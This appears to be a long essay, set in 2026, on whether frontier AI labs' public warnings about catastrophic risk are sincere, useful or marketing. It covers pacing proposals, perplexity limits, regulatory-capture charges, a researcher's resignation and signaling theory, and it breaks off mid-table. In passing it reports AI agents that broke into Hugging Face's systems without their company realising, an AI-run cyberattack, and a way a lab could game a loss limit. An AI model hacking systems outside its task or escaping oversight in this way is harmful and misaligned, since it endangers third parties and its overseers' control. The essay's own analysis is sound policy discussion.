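In a CBS *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Amodei said he talks about the dangers of AI so much because AI companies could otherwise end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew their products were dangerous but didn't talk about it or prevent the harm.

The comparison with tobacco companies makes a strong case for disclosure but a weaker one for position statements. In January 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. They said they put people's health above every other business consideration and promised to fund research into smoking. Over the following decades, they deceived the public about the evidence and withheld much of it. A lab that wants to behave differently therefore has to publish what it finds, including test results and accidents, because expressing concern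 would not distinguish it from the tobacco companies.

Labs also differ from tobacco companies in that they sometimes do not know what their product has done. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026) describes GemStuffer, a security incident in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The Wall Street Journal traced it to OpenAI's agents. Apparently nobody at the company had realised what the agents were doing, so no publication policy would have produced a warning in May.

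A warning that AI might cause a catastrophe has to work through voters and governments, because a person who hears it can do very little alone, unlike a smoker, who can respond to a health warning by quitting. There are signs that it does. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that by mid-September 2026 members of Congress were begging Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. But elections were less than two months away, data centres were unpopular, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned in protest, so nobody can say how much of the alarm in Congress came from what the labs had published.

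Some critics argue that warnings of extinction draw attention away from damage that AI is already doing, for example through biased decisions or false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their predictions beforehand. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

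People who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, present harms worried people much more than existential ones. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, which is that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks.

Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, so their study does not settle what happens in a legislature. People may be able to take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a committee has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has a limited number of reporters. The headlines were also news items rather than statements by AI companies, and readers might respond differently to a warning from the company that sells the product.

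### Letting rivals coordinate

Two labs might each be willing to slow down if the other did. But if each expects the other to race, both will race, even though both would rather slow down together. A public statement can help by changing what each lab expects of the other. It helps much less if one lab secretly wants to race while its rival slows down, since that lab would publish the same statement and then ignore it.

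In the spring of 2023 some people who work on AI safety asked DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each to decide what it thought about a pause in AI development and to announce its view, including its uncertainties. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter on 22 March calling for a six-month pause, and a week later Yudkowsky called for an indefinite one in *Time*. Seven research scientists and engineers at DeepMind had signed the letter, but apparently no one at Anthropic and no researchers at OpenAI had. None of the three companies had responded officially. A lab might usefully say that it would support a pause under certain conditions, or that it would pause if a named competitor agreed to do something specific in return. If a lab thought that silence would make an agreement more likely, it could at least say that it was staying silent on purpose.

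Altman responded that April at an MIT event. He said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Competitors learned something about OpenAI's schedule from this, but not what would make the company stop.

More than three years later, lab employees described the same deadlock in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories. It says that every company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down together.

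Amodei's September essay got a much quicker answer than the 2023 request. He published it at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. By Berkowitz's timeline, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12:30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same employee-level access to OpenAI that Amodei had offered at Anthropic. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path, though "the details need working through". Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" or "oversight" meant. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, everyone would know the whole thing had been a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt.

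The first joint document to follow was much tamer. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, and adds that the government was considering whether to make the accord legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These measures could all be useful, but a company can adopt all three and still develop AI as fast as it likes.

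More was gained when labs published numbers. In September Anthropic released three measurements of its own work: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company said it expected these figures to change if labs began to coordinate on the pace of development.

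On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published something that labs had treated as a closely guarded secret, the perplexity of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For a passage of N tokens,

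perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token) )

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and this falls to 4 if the probability rises to one in four. The expression inside the outer brackets is the pretraining loss, so each measure can be calculated from the other. Pachocki proposed that labs agree on shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until researchers have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

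Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing its perplexity figures and pointed out how much progress they don't capture. Perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from stages of training after pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress. Since GPT-5.2, pretraining has been improving quickly again, so a limit would restrict more now. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was partly an accident of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small.

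In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, consider how a lab might cheat. They imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. It would therefore comply with any minimum set on perplexity. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and in some cases it might be unclear whether a change in training counted as cheating.

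The three also worry that, under a limit, labs could go on discovering better training methods without using them. Capability could then jump when the limit was lifted, or when someone broke it or stole the methods. They still favour a limit, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and others can improve a crude standard later. They would want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and Pachocki had not proposed one.

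OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November, expressed the same idea more generally, calling for "evolving limits". Downes (2026), in a short blog commentary of the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems fair for a limit that can evolve and has no number attached. It is less fair to Pachocki's version, which at least includes something to measure.

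Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores or explain what was wrong with the measure, and four days later the company did both. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve, saying he was "responding in kind" and was eager to work on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss: it misses much of what makes a model capable, labs can easily game it, and it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

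| Matter | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should AI development slow down? | Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed this in September |
| What would slowing down mean? | No shared definition; Anthropic proposes waiting periods, OpenAI limits on capability |
| Employee-level access for outside evaluators | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Publishing pretraining loss | Done by OpenAI and Anthropic |
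| A common limit on loss | Proposed by OpenAI; Kaplan offers to collaborate but has objections |
| Who would check compliance with a limit? | Not settled |

Within three months the two leading labs had matched each other on access and on disclosure, but had not agreed on any limit that would slow either down. This is still more than the 2023 request achieved, and it suggests that labs find it easier to match a specific act than to answer a general appeal. Altman could copy Amodei's offer to evaluators the same day, and Kaplan could copy Pachocki's chart in under two weeks.

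### Attracting staff and supporters

A lab that says it takes the risk of catastrophe seriously should find it easier to hire people who share that concern. The best direct evidence comes from researchers who explained why they moved. Durk Kingma, an OpenAI co-founder, announced in October 2024 that he was joining Anthropic and said its approach to developing AI matched his own beliefs. Jan Leike had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that May, saying he wanted to continue his alignment work at Anthropic.

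Neither of them credited a particular document. Both knew people at Anthropic and had seen the industry from the inside, so they could learn what the company believed without reading its website. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Anthropic's reputation for safety may contribute to this, but a fast-growing company with a popular product and valuable shares would attract engineers anyway. Amodei's account of recruits who cite the company's responsible practices also suggests that the reputation helps, but he runs the company and so is not a neutral source.

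Staff who join for these reasons may later hold the company to them. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, said that the industry was gambling with people's lives, 华尔街见闻 reports. Amodei took up the call to "pace" the frontier two months after the employees' letter made it in July. An employer has an obvious reason to listen when its staff publicly ask for slower development, though the timing does not prove that the letter persuaded him. Outsiders may benefit more from this pressure from staff than from the recruitment itself.

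### What publication can cost

Bensinger accepted in 2022 that labs have good reasons to keep parts of a plan vague. Details might help others build more capable systems, and people might permanently reject a strange but sound idea if it is explained too briefly. Pachocki acknowledged a similar drawback when he published OpenAI's figures, writing that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

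Anthropic's reply revealed even more. Its charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that the company had trained most of the year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and often far fewer.

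Rivals can learn from this disclosure that better methods account for much of the progress, but not what those methods are. They may then spend more on finding them. Lawmakers arguably learn more. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and Amodei's June proposal also relied on a threshold of computing power. If leading models need less computing power than outsiders had assumed, such a threshold could miss some models it was meant to cover. Lawmakers would have found that hard to discover without the lab's help.

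A lab might also publish a view too early and then feel obliged to defend it. Even some people who wanted a pause objected to the 2023 request for this reason. They expected companies to write whatever would keep their investors calm, then stick to it because it was on record. They would have preferred each lab to say when its work would become too dangerous to continue, even if competitors carried on.

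Anthropic's record only partly supports the worry that publishing a view makes it harder for a lab to change its mind. Amodei published an essay in January and had changed his mind about a slowdown by September, though he still rejected a full pause. But if a lab can drop a published view within eight months, the view was a poor guide to what the lab would do next, and readers who relied on it were misled, even if unintentionally.

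When a lab publishes its views, the harm most likely to fall on the public is false reassurance. Leike, who had signed OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes how the company then had to defend its record. The plan may well have honestly described how OpenAI's researchers hoped to solve alignment, but it contained no information about how much staff time and computing power they would get, and people outside the company had little chance of finding out until Leike left.

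## Are labs' warnings about AI a form of marketing?

Many critics think AI labs warn about their technology because the warnings are good for business. They disagree about how the business benefits, and evidence against one explanation often does not weaken the others.

### Three versions of the charge

One explanation is that warnings advertise the product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that AI companies need people to think the technology is extraordinarily good, and that warning of its dangers makes it sound powerful: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks the warnings work as advertising whether or not the speakers intend it, and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Critics of Anthropic call this "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global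 Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Some of these critics are competitors. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to promote its Mythos model.

A second group of critics alleges regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. They argue that frightened lawmakers pass strict rules that a rich company can afford to follow and its smaller rivals cannot. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of this in October 2023. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he feared a few companies would end up controlling AI. Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running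 a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

Gary Marcus, an academic and a prominent critic of AI hype, has a third explanation, which concerns talk of slowing down. When OpenAI and Anthropic both raised the possibility in June 2026, they had just filed preliminary papers to sell shares to the public. Marcus told the news agency AFP that this looked like "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash", according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

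In the first explanation, the company is trying to impress people with AI's danger, while in the third it is trying to calm them down. A company could do both, perhaps by impressing investors and calming voters. But if a critic treats every alarming statement as advertising and every soothing one as reassurance, no statement could refute the critic's theory. It is fairer to ask what we would expect to see if each explanation were true.

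| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product | Most companies with AI to sell issue them, and stress the power of their models more than their own failures |
| Warnings bring rules that shut out competitors | The lab asks for rules that are harder on its rivals than on itself |
| Talk of a slowdown calms the public | It begins near a share sale, costs the lab little and fades afterwards |

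### What technology executives say

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely published *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* in his newsletter, Obsolete. In it he collected what the leaders of the biggest technology companies had said about human extinction from AI. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and all nine had beaten the stock market since the release of ChatGPT. Elon Musk was the only current leader of such a company to say explicitly that AI poses an existential risk.

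Most of the others played the risk down or ignored it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, had perhaps gained more from the boom than anyone. He compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. But Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Google's Sundar Pichai once said humanity might lose control of the technology.

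Mark Zuckerberg apparently thought warnings about AI were bad for business. Lovely cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which describes a 2014 meeting where Zuckerberg and several of his researchers, including LeCun, tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI.

Lovely also found that the executives who did warn became more optimistic about AI as their companies grew. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. Amodei published a long essay about AI's benefits a month later, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely argues that the companies no longer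 needed frightening stories to attract investors and engineers, and had more to fear from regulators.

This is good evidence that warnings of extinction don't generally help companies sell AI, but weaker evidence that they don't help Anthropic. Amazon can sell cloud computing without persuading anyone that it has the world's most powerful model. Anthropic sells little except its models and has a reputation for handling them carefully, so a warning might help it without helping Amazon.

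The trend that Lovely described has also reversed. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both sharpened their warnings as they prepared to sell shares, as we would expect if the warnings were advertising. But their models were also becoming more dangerous. In July OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In August it said that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Altman had criticised Anthropic for this kind of warning. A company that simply reported what it saw would also have sounded more alarmed in those months.

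### Did the warnings cost Anthropic customers?

Anthropic's sales have grown rapidly, although it should have suffered more than its rivals if warnings put customers off. In October 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei 2025) reported that annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. It had reached $47 billion by May 2026 and $65 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn. Strong demand for coding tools drove part of this growth.

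Some of Anthropic's positions did harm the company. The Pentagon blacklisted it in February 2026 after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That summer Anthropic disagreed with the White House about how serious a security flaw was, and the government responded with export controls that forced its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company was isolated in almost every major policy fight but that its business customers kept paying premium prices. Most of the harm came from refusing certain uses of Claude and arguing with officials, so it is little evidence of how much a lab suffers for warning people that AI might kill them.

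The revenue figures rule out the idea that warnings ruin a lab's business, but we can't tell from them whether the warnings helped sales. The warnings may have impressed customers, or customers may have ignored them because Claude wrote good code. Anthropic may even have lost some customers over them and still grown quickly. To find out, we would need to compare Anthropic with a similar company that had equally good models but gave no warnings, and no such company exists.

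Even if the warnings increased sales, that wouldn't show why Anthropic issued them, because people sometimes profit from saying things they would have said anyway. Amodei was warning about AI when there was much less money in it, though that can't show whether money affects what he says now.

Some people in the industry think the warnings have hurt everyone's business. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI and encouraging opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that the cause was a loss of trust, and that the best criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Baker may be overestimating Amodei's influence, but if investors believe the warnings are damaging the industry, it is harder to argue that warning the public is obviously good marketing.

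### Do the proposed rules shut out competitors?

Anthropic answers the charge of regulatory capture mainly by pointing to the details of the laws it supports. California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect startups, and that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. His co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

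Anthropic may have had more than one reason to favour the exemption. Amodei told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". Either way, the exemption helps small rivals, which is the opposite of what Sacks alleges.

It does less for medium-sized ones. If complying with a law costs every company $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold and about 0.015 percent for one with revenue of $65 billion. Large companies therefore have some advantage under almost any rule with fixed costs, but a rule that favours them slightly can still be worth having. Kahn accepts that they have this advantage but points out that restaurant chains also find it easier to follow food safety rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

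LeCun is more worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack that an AI system had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator responded by calling for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. The hack of Hugging Face the following summer showed that AI agents can carry out serious attacks by themselves. It makes the danger harder to dismiss as an invention, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's report was accurate.

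On open weights, Anthropic's safety arguments match its commercial interests. Amodei argues that once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw access or improve the safeguards. This is true, and it is also a reason to regulate models that compete with Anthropic's on price. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that both companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. When Huang organised a letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict them, Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Amodei responded that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and he described less capable open models as "a public good".

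Other proposals are harder to explain as regulatory capture. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would slow the leading labs first and give others time to catch up. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. A cynic could reply that Anthropic wants strict rules because it is good at following them, but by that reasoning, supporting either weak or strict rules would count as evidence of capture.

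The accusers have interests too. When LeCun defended open models, he worked at Meta, which was giving its own models away, and Sacks is a technology investor. These interests don't make them wrong, just as Anthropic's interest in regulation doesn't make Anthropic wrong.

### Was the talk of a slowdown for investors?

Marcus is right about the timing. Both companies announced in early June 2026 that they had filed to sell shares, and both discussed slowing down within days. At that point the talk required no sacrifice from them. Anthropic's proposal for a pause depended on no competitor taking advantage of it, and The Star reports that this condition is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon.

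But the idea was older than the share sales. OpenAI had been calling since 2023 for an international body that could limit the growth of AI capabilities. Amodei also announced the six-week delay and the proposed speed limit eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company already had its money. If the only purpose of the June statement had been to get through the share sale, Anthropic could have dropped the subject by then.

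This is some evidence against Marcus's view, though it isn't conclusive. Anthropic still has a share price and a public reputation to protect, and OpenAI has yet to sell its shares. The public also didn't become calmer between June and November. In September, an Anthropic researcher's resignation caused the biggest panic about AI so far.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry after three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his view that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He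 thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust anyone else to be as careful.

Coxon anticipated the charge that he was helping to sell AI. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. If anything, he said, senior people use milder words with the press than in private.

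His complaint was narrower than many of the headlines suggested. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding by themselves whether to build this technology. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that it would have to if the race continued.

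The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and his personal estimate of the chance was more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to get one. He said the risk from current models was low, and that his worry was superintelligence that might emerge from recursive self-improvement.

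Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted a thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

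Coxon's post passed 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning, but Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The British politician Darren Jones called for an international treaty. He noted that people disagreed about whether this was the end of humanity or "marketing hype" before a share sale, and wrote that governments had to step in "either way".

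Anthropic did not comment at first. A spokesperson later said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", that it had always been open about AI's risks, and that it wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. The company's response, as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, neither endorses nor disputes Hubinger's 10 percent figure.

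The timing of Hubinger's post made people suspicious, because Anthropic was reportedly hoping to sell shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw the post as "either a nightmare communications gaffe or a calculated dose of fear marketing".

Coxon's finances count against the second reading. Anthropic employees receive no equity until they have stayed six months, and he left two months before that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he says in Axios' *Scoop*. Giving up money is better evidence of sincerity than words alone. But he kept his equity in OpenAI, so he could still profit if frightening talk raises the value of every frontier lab, as the advertising explanation implies. That motive seems far-fetched, since he had just said publicly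 that OpenAI was acting irresponsibly. His sacrifice is also not evidence of the motives of Hubinger and Marks, who kept their jobs.

Coxon planned publicity for his post, giving the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive story to run alongside it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Coxon also asked AI safety groups to spread the post. But Lambert considers him sincere and rejects the theory of a plot for regulatory capture, mainly because nobody involved seems to have known how widely the post would spread. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* presents the affair as a company losing control of its own story.

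The post's 150 million views don't suggest a clever campaign either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post with similar earlier warnings. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Between February and September, most Americans turned against data centres. Lichtenberg also cites research on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it. These cascades can spread false claims as easily as true ones, so the post's reach is no evidence that Coxon is right.

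Hubinger's own words are the best reason to doubt that this was advertising. An advertiser might boast that its product is dangerously powerful, but it would be much less likely to tell investors, weeks before a share sale, that it has no plan for controlling the product and may not be on track to find one. The TechCrunch editor Sean O'Kane made a similar point, saying that the hacking incidents that summer gave the impression that companies did not fully understand their models. His colleague Kirsten Korosec thought the warnings could still work as a boast, since nobody worries about losing control of a weak model, and that investors might pay more for a dangerous one. The Chinese news site ifeng reported their discussion.

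Anthropic's share sale didn't settle whether labs' warnings are marketing. The company repeated the warning of existential risk in its prospectus, and the share price still rose 17 percent on the first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The warning evidently didn't frighten investors off, but they may have bought the shares because of Anthropic's revenue.

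The simplest explanation is that several Anthropic employees said what they thought, in their own names, at an awkward time for the company. "Blunder" isn't quite the right word for that, because it assumes that Anthropic itself was speaking.

### Cal Newport's objection

The computer scientist Cal Newport was furious with Anthropic's researchers, but he thinks they are sincere and weren't mainly trying to sell anything. He also thinks they are wrong, and that their sincerity makes them dangerous.

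In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport is outraged by the conduct of an American company's employees, who had said that they were building something like a weapon of mass destruction, that they might not be able to stop it going off by accident, and that they would carry on. In a second post, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that they are mistaken because nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and many key innovations are still missing. He says labs avoid this problem by claiming that their models will work it out for themselves.

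These two complaints are compatible, even though a false threat shouldn't frighten anyone. Someone who fires a gun he wrongly believes to be loaded has still done something terrible. Newport also thinks the false belief causes damage, because people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the harm they do along the way. He sees the hack of Hugging Face as an example.

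Newport traces the danger to one kind of AI agent. An agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. Millions of programmers use agents with few problems. The ones that worry Newport have hacking tools, a model with its safeguards removed, few limits on what they may do, and days to work without supervision. He says labs could stop developing these with almost no loss of revenue.

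This is the most useful part of Newport's argument because it describes something a lab could do immediately, but it may understate what the lab would give up. An agent that can work alone for days is worth more to a customer than one that needs constant supervision, so the dangerous capability is more closely tied to what labs sell than Newport suggests. One reader of his second post added that labs have to test what their models can do without restrictions because other people will eventually use them that way.

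Newport's claim that superintelligence is a fairy tale is less convincing. He asserts that many innovations are missing without naming them, and AI progress in 2026 has been very fast. Lambert makes a more careful case for doubt. He accepts that AI systems are already superhuman at some kinds of mathematics and are speeding up research, but argues that they remain weak in intuition and creativity, and that human bottlenecks will prevent runaway self-improvement. He thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, but he takes the risk of AI-caused disasters seriously.

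### Motive and accuracy

In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Reed Albergotti, a technology editor who has spent years weighing what companies say about themselves, concludes that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also reports a reply from the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira. Shapira agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but says that the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on, and that its example makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

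A lab's warning about AI can serve as marketing and still be sincere and correct. A locksmith who warns about burglaries may be honestly worried, may sell more locks as a result, and may be right that burglaries are increasing. The fact that he sells locks is a good reason to check the police figures, but we can't infer from his business or his sincerity whether he is right, since honest locksmiths can be mistaken about crime.

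There are no statistics on human extinction, so the nearest substitute is the judgement of people with less to gain than the labs. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, has put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. These are guesses about something that has never happened, and other serious researchers put the risk close to zero. But the survey took place four years before Anthropic sold any shares to the public, so the share sale can't explain its results.

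## What turns a published statement into a commitment?

Readers can learn something about a lab from a statement it publishes only if some other companies would not have made the same statement. If a lab writes "Advanced AI could be dangerous, and we take that danger seriously," the sentence may well be true, but readers learn almost nothing about the lab from it, because a company that cared only about profit would publish it too.

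Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can be useful when both sides want the same thing. A friend who says which restaurant she is waiting in has no reason to lie. Cheap talk becomes less useful as interests diverge, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much less in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

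To apply their model to a lab, suppose the lab knows how dangerous its technology is on a scale from 0 to 100, while the public knows only that every level is equally likely. The public wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires, and the lab wants rules 10 points weaker. If the public believed any number the lab gave, the lab would understate the danger, so the public has to ignore exact numbers.

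The lab can still be believed if it sends one of two vague messages, "serious" when the danger is above 70 and "manageable" when it is below. The public responds with rules at the middle of the range each message covers, which is 85 for "serious" and 35 for "manageable". When the danger is exactly 70, the lab wants rules of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so it has no reason to lie when the danger is higher or lower. But if the lab wants rules 25 or more points weaker than the public does, the public should ignore whatever the lab says.

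A costly signal is an act that an insincere speaker would lose more than they gain by imitating. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) uses education as its example. Suppose a degree raises a worker's pay by 50, and the effort of getting it costs an able worker 30 and a less able one 70. Only able workers will get degrees, so employers can use degrees to identify them, even if the students learn nothing useful. The size of the cost matters less than how much it differs between the two kinds of worker. If the degree cost everyone 30, everyone would get one, and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

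Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy believes it will fight. A lab binds itself in this way when it gives someone else the power to stop it, or arranges to suffer a serious loss if it breaks its word.

### A worked example

Suppose an observer gives even odds that a lab is serious about safety, meaning that it would give up a lot of money for it. Serious labs issue a statement of concern with probability 0.9, and unserious labs do so with probability 0.8. These numbers are invented, but the gap between them is small for a good reason, since the statement is free. After reading it, the observer should think the lab is serious with probability

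(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

Now suppose the lab takes a costly step, such as holding back a profitable model, which serious labs do with probability 0.6 and unserious labs with probability 0.1. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86, that the lab is serious.

| What the observer sees | Probability if serious | Probability if unserious | Belief that the lab is serious |
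|---|---|---|---|
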